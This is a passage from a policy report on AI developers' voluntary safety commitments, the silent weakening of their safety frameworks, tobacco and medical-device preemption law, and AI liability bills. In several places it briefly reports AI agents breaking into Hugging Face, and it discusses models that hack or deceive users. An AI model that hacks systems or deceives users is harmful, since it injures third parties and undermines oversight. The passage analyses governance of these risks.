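The defence is also stronger where outsiders can measure the results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws on the history of consumer products and energy to recommend combining an industry's expertise with independent checks on its safety claims. Such checks address the weak point in the model of Maxwell and colleagues because they help the public see what a code achieves. US law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases, which allowed researchers to discover that Responsible Care was not reducing them. By contrast,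 the draft advertisements cigarette companies sent to Robert Meyner were confidential.

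## AI developers' voluntary commitments

AI developers publish most of their safety promises, so outsiders can score them and compare successive versions. Between July 2023 and December 2026, the leading developers joined at least six sets of commitments. The table below covers the main five.

| Commitments | Who signed or agreed | Main duties | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, July and September 2023 | 15 companies | Test models before release, protect them from theft, label AI-generated content, share information about risks | No outside check on compliance, no penalty |
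| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 organisations | Publish a safety framework, and hold back a model whose risk stays above the threshold | A promise to explain changes publicly, no penalty |
| US government review framework, August 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others | Let the government review frontier models | Government review on unpublished terms |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Monitor models, keep them from breaking into computer systems, report to a board committee | Outside auditors, no announced means of enforcement |
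| Paris Call, November 2026 | Ten companies and six countries | Outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents | No deadlines or common risk limits |

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined them in September. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) summarises the commitments, which included internal and external testing before release and safeguards against hackers and disloyal staff.

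The companies did not say how test results would affect their decisions. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists this among the most notable omissions. A developer could run every promised test, find a serious danger and release the model without breaking its commitments. The companies also promised to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, "only when intended". Anyone who has the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. The promise covered theft and leaks, but a company could still choose to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

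The government presented the pledges as a first step and said it was moving "urgently on regulatory action" while it worked with the companies, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The pledges therefore did not prevent the first federal rule, which ended because of a change of administration.

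The Seoul commitments went further by tying test results to a decision about release. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, companies' approaches "may evolve", but companies would report any changes publicly and give their reasons. The signatories, of which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20, agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. METR found only twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025, so by that count at least eight signatories were ten months late. According to the institute, speakers at the French summit emphasised the benefits of AI over its potential harms.

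### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues found that the twelve frameworks left companies a great deal of discretion. They also scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers then imagined a company that matched the best score among the twelve on each criterion. The table compares this company with the median.

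| Part of the framework | Median | Best of all twelve combined | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 |

The gap is widest for governance, which covers who makes safety decisions and who checks them. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, but the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Banks and airlines have used these practices for decades, so they need no new science. Developers may have a better excuse for low scores on risk analysis, because some of the methods do not exist yet.

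Many of the criteria came from nuclear power and aviation, which took decades to build up their practices, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could raise its score by adding sentences to its framework. But the comparison between companies does not depend on how AI measures up to older industries, and it shows that a typical developer could triple its score by promising what at least one competitor has already promised.

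### Changes that companies did not spell out

Companies revise their frameworks, so a score for one version is weak evidence of how the next would score. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the twelve frameworks and the companies' published explanations for their revisions. Seven companies had published at least two numbered or dated versions.

Zhu compared successive versions of each commitment and looked for material changes. A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the duty is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Changing "we will test every model" to "we may test models", for example, would be material. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

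A change is announced if the answer is yes, and partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying how it changed. It is silent if the account does not mention it at all. The silent revision rate comes in a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Eight revisions came with an account that Zhu could check in this way. They contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 (34%) were partly announced, meaning the company told readers roughly where to look but left them to find the change. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30%.

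| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
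| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

The table leaves out xAI because the measure applies only to revisions that a company explained, and xAI explained none of its four. It also leaves out five small or medium revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. The 64% therefore describes only revisions that companies explained in prose or in a list. It would be lower if it included the redlined revisions, which have a silent rate of zero by definition.

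Some of the changes made a commitment much harder to check. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that could substantially speed up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had said it would "continue to enable external research and government access". Its next version kept only an option to use outside evaluators, and OpenAI did not mention this among the twelve changes it listed.

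Zhu found that, with xAI's revisions included, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to about 48% of all material changes if 173 new commitments are also counted. A new commitment may compensate for a weaker old one, but Zhu's figures do not show how often this happened. On the strict count, companies made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

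Zhu thinks this pattern fits decoupling better than carelessness, which would leave out good and bad changes equally often. But Zhu does not conclude that anyone hid changes on purpose. The people who write a list of changes may be proudest of what they have added.

A model from Anthropic's Claude family first coded all 710 comparisons using Zhu's written rules. Zhu then checked 244 of them individually and sampled 45 of the rest. Claude models later repeated the work, and Zhu reviewed the disagreements, but no other person coded the texts independently. In a sample of 50 comparisons, two other Claude models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from Zhu's codes. They put the share of weakenings at 78% and 77%, compared with Zhu's 85%. The main findings held, but the exact percentages could easily be several points off. Models from one family may also make the same errors,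 and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study.

### The rewriting of Anthropic's policy

A revision to a developer's framework can be hard to judge when the developer doesn't publish a redline showing what changed. Anthropic has published redlines for five of the seven revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy, more than any other developer, but not for the largest, the move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in 2026.

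The rewrite weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments and strengthened four. In its announcement, Anthropic was open about the general direction and explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made unilaterally. But it clearly described only 28 of the 86 material changes, covered another 31 in general remarks, and omitted the other 27.

One of those 27 changes removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards than the standard ones. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document without saying in the announcement where they had gone. That document lists the changes made across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions from its website, so outsiders cannot check whether the list is accurate.

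There is a reasonable argument for loosening a unilateral promise. A company that binds itself alone may lose customers to competitors that don't, and the public gains little if a less careful developer takes its place. The same argument also supports a law, because a law would bind the competitors too.

Anthropic also had more commitments to weaken than most developers. Zhu found 69 in version 2.2 of its framework, compared with 33 in Google DeepMind's version 2.0 and 40 in Microsoft's first framework. A company that makes few commitments and words them vaguely gives critics fewer chances to show that it has loosened one. The law may even encourage vagueness. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

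California's law also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's code of practice calls for a record of how and why a framework changed. Like the promise made at Seoul, both allow a general explanation that omits particular changes. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction, which a redline would largely provide. There is no sign yet that the California law has made companies more open. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and 67% for the five completed after, but eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect.

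### The White House accord

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to develop a process for the government to review frontier models. The leading companies agreed to the resulting process at the White House in early August. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the administration did not plan to publish it. Outsiders therefore could not learn which models it covered, what thresholds it set, or whether companies were complying. Fortune reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy.

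*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump met AI executives on 29 September and published the next agreement, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Other accounts call the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

The six companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking. Outside evaluators are to assess the companies, and an independent committee of each board is to review internal reports on these controls. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce these commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to Scribner, Mills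 and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other". He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

Companies can police their competitors when they can see what those competitors are doing. Many of the complaints to Britain's drug-marketing regulator came from rival companies, which could read the advertisements. An AI developer cannot examine a competitor's unreleased model or read its internal test results. The developer may learn of a failure only after a competitor's model has harmed someone outside the company that built it, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

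According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in, and that the company had ignored them. The promise about oversight staff would have to make managers listen to such concerns. If the company ignored its staff again, outsiders would probably find out only from a leak or from an auditor with access to the staff involved.

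Londono (2026) defends the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. Londono calls it "in many ways a positive step" that charts a path towards self-regulation, while other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters that the accord was "a start". It does look better than what existed before. The 2023 pledges gave company boards no role, and the accord's six signers include Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, and xAI, which had revised its own framework four times without explanation. Congress was deadlocked, so the realistic alternative that autumn may have been no new federal commitment.

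Critics instead compared the accord with a law. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This matters most for the audits, because a company that chooses both the auditor and what gets audited can keep a promise of outside auditing without letting outsiders examine its most worrying model. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

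Both sides could be right, since an accord can improve on the previous position and still fall well short of a law. They disagree about whether the accord makes a law less likely. Zuckerberg's description suggests that more will follow, but the administration presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

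### A standards authority and two more agreements

Some developers want a permanent body to set and run safety tests. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led organisation similar to FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a proposed industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would test advanced models before release.

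Common tests would fix a basic weakness of the frameworks, which is that each developer writes, applies and can rewrite its own standard. They would also let customers and regulators compare models. But the authority could repeat the history of CORESTA, the tobacco industry's research association, if the companies it tests also control its budget and methods. The power to delay a release would make it much stronger than any of the agreements so far. Without that power, companies could ignore its advice.

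France organised the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta, and neither the United States nor China signed. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026), the call promises outside testing "where appropriate", which leaves open who decides what is appropriate.

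Less than four weeks later, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that talks began after King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that organises conferences, drafted the text.

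Each new agreement can add a useful duty, but a growing number of overlapping agreements makes it harder to track what any one company has promised. Google, for instance, has accepted the White House accord and the Dumfries principles but not the Paris Call.

### Rigorous enough to rely on, too immature for law

To explain how AI testing can support self-regulation even when the tests are useful, Yew and Judge point to two claims that developers make about the science of evaluation.

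Developers describe their tests as rigorous but the science of testing as immature. Anthropic's policy says that its evaluations provide "strong evidence" about a model's skill, and OpenAI's refers to evaluations that are "science-backed". Yet in 2023 OpenAI told the US government that evaluation practices were "nascent" and that public effort should go into developing them. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited the same immaturity as a reason to avoid prescriptive laws.

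According to Yew and Judge, the two claims reinforce each other. The immaturity of the science justifies more research, which government institutes and academics carry out, some of them with industry money. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, help pay for the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers. The research makes the tests look more scientific, which makes voluntary frameworks look like adequate regulation while legislators wait for the science to mature. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land in advance to deprive a wildfire of fuel.

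They add that the frameworks may require little of companies. When Anthropic introduced its policy in 2023, it assured customers that the policy "will not alter current uses of Claude". They also note that the UK AI Security Institute often does not publish its results, so its involvement may reassure people who cannot see what it found.

Both claims can be true, since a developer may have strong evidence that a model is bad at chemistry but little idea of whether it would deceive its users. But a company is being inconsistent if it cites the rigour of a test to justify releasing a model and the immaturity of the same test to oppose a law. A result that is too uncertain to support legislation is also a weak basis for releasing the model to hundreds of millions of people.

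Zhu found that three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments loosened them, whereas revisions that followed the science would probably tighten some and loosen others. This pattern weakens a developer's possible defense that it can revise a framework in weeks, while a bad law may last for decades. Some of the loosening may have been sensible, since the first version of a rule can be too strict.

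The immaturity of safety tests is an argument against only some laws. Writing a particular benchmark into a statute would be unwise, because new models may make it obsolete within months. But a law can require companies to report serious incidents, publish their test results or admit independent inspectors even while the tests are poor. Inspectors are more useful when the tests are poor, because the company's own results are then weaker evidence that a model is safe.

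Yew and Judge's evidence is mainly what companies have written. It shows that companies have used the argument from immaturity, but not that it changed any legislator's vote. Companies' behaviour towards bills is a better test.

### Companies that warn about their own products

AI developers have broadly told the public that their products are dangerous, unlike the cigarette companies, which denied that theirs were in the Frank Statement. After signing the White House accord, Amodei repeated that AI has "very real risks" and said that ways to address them were still being discussed. He has been the most prominent of several developers calling for slower frontier development.

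Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in the prospectus for its planned share sale. According to Duball, the company wrote that its models' autonomous abilities could increase the potential for harm because "errors, misalignment, or security exploits may result in real-world consequences". Tobacco companies, by contrast, kept comparable judgements in internal files for decades.

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, public warnings should make regulation harder to forestall. If the warnings persuaded people that a law was worth 15 instead of 10, and campaigning for it still cost 4, a voluntary code would have to be worth 11 instead of 6 to end the campaign. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have little reason to issue such warnings.

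Some of the warnings have less generous explanations. A company selling shares has to disclose important risks, and doing so protects it if investors later sue. Telling customers that a model could be dangerous also tells them that it is powerful. Warnings about future catastrophes may draw attention away from harms that users already suffer. People who find a company candid about danger may also trust its safeguards too much, which would make a voluntary code seem more valuable without improving it.

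Tobacco companies wrongly told smokers that there was no proof of danger. AI developers acknowledge that AI is dangerous, but they may still be delaying regulation as tobacco companies did. They tell the public that they are managing the danger, which is much harder to check than whether the danger exists.

### The bills in Congress

Developers have supported some federal legislation. According to Rubio-Licht, OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, by mid-September 2026. In June of that year, a frontier developer published a complete plan for federal regulation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan would turn recent and pending laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and strengthen the government centre that tests frontier models.

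This support counts against the idea that developers want only voluntary rules, but the June plan would also preempt the states, meaning federal law would cancel state rules on the same subject. If the states' best ideas went into a strong federal law, companies would have one consistent set of duties and the public might lose little. But if Congress then weakened the law or failed to update it, the states could no longer fill the gap. State legislatures have so far regulated AI more actively than Congress, so an industry might gladly accept a moderate federal law in return for stopping state rules.

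*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but would create a regulator that could block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. OpenAI's support for such a bill is hard to dismiss as purely defensive, although a company risks little by supporting a bill that is unlikely to pass when the president opposes federal legislation.

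On 14 September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating over a tougher draft. The draft would have given AI companies a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), allowed the government to block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws.

Two weeks later the negotiations had stalled. On the morning of 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might not even introduce a bill before the election. The same day, a Republican objection blocked a Senate bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Warner said he would keep trying, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. That afternoon, six companies promised at the White House to accept reviews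 voluntarily.

The timing suggests that the accord forestalled legislation, but does not prove it. The report on the stalled talks appeared hours before the accord, so the published text could not have caused the deadlock. But senators already knew the meeting was coming, because Axios had reported it five days earlier. One senator blocked Warner's bill. A single objection is enough when a sponsor tries to pass a bill without a full vote, so the episode does not show what a majority wanted. Trump opposed federal legislation with or without an accord.

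The accord gave opponents of a law something to cite, much as the Cigarette Advertising Code had in 1964. House Speaker Mike Johnson stood beside Trump to announce it and told reporters that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier congressional task force. As of early December, Congress had passed none of the three major proposals before it to regulate frontier AI.

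## Safety claims and certificates in court

People harmed by a product can sue its maker for carelessness, a product defect or deception, even where no statute regulates the product in detail. A company that has passed a test or earned a certificate will usually cite that in its defence. How much this helps depends on the legal effect a legislature or court has given the test or certificate.

### Three kinds of protection

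The strongest legal defense is preemption, which can defeat most injury claims in the United States because they arise under state law. If Congress has barred states from adding to the federal requirements for a product, a judge may dismiss a claim without hearing evidence on whether the product was safe.

A seller can also use a test as evidence that it took reasonable care, but the jury weighs it with everything else and may find it unconvincing. *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 appeal, shows why following an industry's usual practice does not prove reasonable care. Two coal barges sank in a gale off New Jersey after their tugs, which had no working radios, missed the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution and that courts decide how much care the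 law requires. For the same reason, following a voluntary code does not prove that a seller took reasonable care.

When certification creates a presumption of compliance, the court assumes that the seller met its legal duty unless the other side produces evidence that it did not. That evidence is hardest to produce when it is in the seller's own files.

| Protection | Effect of the test or certificate | What the injured person can still do |
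|---|---|---|
| Legal preemption | The court dismisses claims that federal law displaces | Bring any claim that federal law leaves in place |
| Presumption | The court assumes that the seller met its duty | Produce evidence that it did not |
| Evidence of reasonable care | The jury weighs it with the other evidence | Argue that the test was weak or irrelevant |

### Philip Morris and the word "light"

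Philip Morris, a subsidiary of Altria, relied on preemption in *Altria Group v. Good*. Three smokers in Maine sued it under the state's law against deceptive trade practices, accusing it of presenting light cigarettes as less harmful than they were, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court rules state law not preempted in light cigarettes case* (2008). They alleged that the company knew smokers would get as much tar and nicotine from its light brands as from regular ones.

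The company's first argument relied on the federal law that requires health warnings on cigarette packets and stops states from imposing their own advertising rules "based on smoking and health". In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court had already ruled that this law blocked claims that cigarette advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, but not claims of fraud.

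Philip Morris also argued that the FTC had authorised "light" claims. According to its brief, the FTC had required companies to disclose machine-measured yields and let them use words such as "light" as shorthand for the results. If so, a state court that punished a company for using the word would undermine federal policy.

A similar argument had already worked in Illinois, where the state Supreme Court overturned a $10.1 billion award against Philip Morris in 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Trade Commission Guidance Regarding Tar and Nicotine Yields in Cigarettes* (2008), the court relied partly on FTC guidance and settlements that it believed had "specifically authorized" such terms.

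In its brief in *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good*, the Department of Justice told the US Supreme Court that Philip Morris had misdescribed the FTC's actions. The brief pointed out that the FTC had never required companies to advertise their yields. The companies' voluntary agreement had prevented such a rule in 1970, so they had no such rule to cite in 2008. The 1966 guidance covered only factual statements of yield and did not have the force of law. No federal rule defined "light".

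The brief also described research that Philip Morris had not shown the FTC, so any approval the FTC gave was based on incomplete information. In 1967 a company vice president reported that the machine's figures appeared "erroneous and misleading", because smokers compensated. By 1974 the company had a machine that could copy an individual's smoking. A 1975 report based on it found that people in the study took in as much smoke from Marlboro Lights as from regular Marlboros. In 1998, Philip Morris and three other manufacturers still told the FTC that the evidence for compensation was "highly equivocal".

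On 15 December 2008 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the smokers could sue. It held that Maine's duty not to deceive was not a regulation of smoking and health, so the labelling law did not displace it. The FTC's earlier decisions gave no basis for preemption either, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good*.

The FTC had withdrawn its guidance a few weeks before. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Leibowitz* said that companies could no longer wrap their ratings "in a cloak of government sponsorship". After the withdrawal, the FTC would judge statements of tar yield like any other advertising claim.

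The Supreme Court did not decide whether Philip Morris had deceived anyone. In 2010 a federal judge in Maine refused to let buyers of light cigarettes sue as a class, which left each smoker with a claim worth far less than the cost of bringing it.

### How deeply the government looked

Two medical device cases show how a thorough government review can block a legal claim that a lighter review would allow. Both depended on a 1976 law that bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones for a device.

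| | *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) | *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Pacemaker lead (the wire to the heart) | Balloon catheter for opening arteries |
| What went wrong | The lead failed, and Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery | The balloon burst in Charles Riegel's artery |
| What the FDA had asked | Is it substantially equivalent to a device already on the market? | Is there reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective? |
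| Average time for such a review | 20 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Supreme Court's answer | The claims could go ahead | Federal law blocked the main claims |

In Lohr's case, the FDA had compared the lead with older devices and had not set safety requirements for its design, so a jury could find the design unsafe without contradicting any federal decision. In Riegel's case, the FDA had examined the catheter itself, and Medtronic needed permission to change the approved design in ways that affected safety. The Court reasoned that a jury demanding a safer design would be adding to the FDA's requirements.

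Few devices received this protection. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through the lighter process and approved 32 through the full one. Patients injured by a fully approved device can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's own rules. But in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Court barred patients from suing a company for deceiving the FDA to get its device on the market, leaving the agency to deal with such fraud. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter in *Riegel*, argued that Congress passed the 1976 law to protect patients from dangerous devices, not to take away their right to compensation.

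A thorough review does not always block a claim, because its legal effect depends on the limits Congress sets. The FDA reviews new drugs at least as closely as high-risk devices, yet in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court let a musician sue over a drug's label after an injection led to the loss of part of her arm. Congress had not written a preemption clause for drugs like the one for devices, and the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA.

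Passing an evaluation is unlikely, on its own, to preempt state claims against an AI developer. Tests run by the developer or by an evaluator it invites in impose no federal requirement. The government reviews that leading companies accepted in August 2026 rest on an agreement rather than a statute, so they are a weak basis for preemption.

### The European presumption of conformity

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives technical standards a larger legal role. It states many of its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems, and harmonised standards supply the detail. If the European Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" is also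 available for general-purpose AI models.

Following a standard can also spare a company an outside inspection. Developers of most high-risk systems assess their own products, but developers of certain biometric systems, such as some kinds of facial recognition, may do so only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or official substitutes for them. Otherwise a notified body, the kind of certifier that TÜV Rheinland was for PIP, must assess the system.

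Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through a joint committee. Their members are national standards bodies, which nominate the experts. Many of those experts work for companies that will have to follow the standards, and large companies can more easily pay staff to attend years of meetings than consumer groups can. The arrangement resembles the one that gave the tobacco industry influence over ISO's cigarette tests, except that the Commission provides a public check. It requested the AI standards, decides whether to publish a reference to the finished text, and can issue its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver or their work falls short. An ISO certificate therefore creates no presumption of conformity unless the underlying standard has gone through this process.

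The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and authorities can act against a system that follows the rules but still presents a risk. It also does not decide claims for compensation. A 2024 directive on defective products explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a breach of mandatory safety rules can lead a court to presume that a product was defective, but following a standard does not prove that the product was free of defects.

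### California's offer to certified developers

California considered giving AI developers much stronger protection through Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, which would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models and applications. Under the March 2025 version, certification would have brought "civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model or application", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

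The standards were to be voluntary, so developers needed a reason to accept them. The Office of Sen. McNerney explained that developers who earned a certificate would qualify for legal protections, and that they could lose the certificate if they fell short of the standards. This incentive might have led a developer that would otherwise have ignored the standards to make a safer product.

But immunity also weakens the reason to fix faults that a certifier overlooks. Suppose a fault has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a repair costing $1 million would cut that chance to 0.5%. The repair prevents an expected $1.5 million of harm, so it is worth making. If the developer would have to pay for a share *s* of any harm, the repair saves it money only when

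*s* × (0.02 − 0.005) × $100 million > $1 million

So *s* must be greater than two-thirds. With full immunity, *s* is zero, and a developer that cared only about money would fix the fault only if the certifier required it. Lawsuits are an imperfect incentive too, because even without immunity *s* is low for harms that victims cannot trace to a model.

By May 2025 the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). An injured person could therefore win by showing that the developer had been careless. Later versions focused on who may assess AI systems. The legislature passed the bill on 30 August 2026, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

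California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from carrying out audits needed to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. Xinhua's account mentions no immunity for developers that pass an assessment, or presumption in their favour.

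Even without special legal protection, a developer can offer a safety assessment as evidence of reasonable care. More developers may soon have one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A claimant could respond by asking who chose the auditor and what the auditor was not allowed to see.

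### Liability in the federal proposals

The Trump administration has argued that existing liability law would control AI better than new rules. But Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes harm, or how careful a developer must be. A model's behaviour depends on both the company that trained it and the customer who gave it instructions, so each can blame the other.

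Several members of Congress have proposed clearer rules. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

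The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would hold developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July, is an obvious example. If the final text imposed liability without requiring proof of carelessness, a record of passed tests would be no defence. The sponsors also want civil penalties and describe the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

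Earlier proposals would have given developers more protection from state laws. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The September Senate draft would also have overridden state laws. By December, Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three main frontier bills would preempt stronger state laws, and they called this a remarkable political shift.

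The table separates measures that have become law from those that remain proposals.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enacted | Presumption of conformity for systems that follow harmonised standards |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | Criteria for AI verifiers and a register of auditors |
| House draft, June | Proposal | Three-year bar on state laws aimed at developing AI models |
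| Senate draft, September | Proposal, talks stalled that month | Duty of care, and an override of state AI laws |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Proposal | Criminal and civil liability for developers and operators of agents that hack |
| CLAIM Act | Proposal | Easier lawsuits by third parties |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposal | Liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and civil penalties |

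California, New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### When the safety claim is the offence

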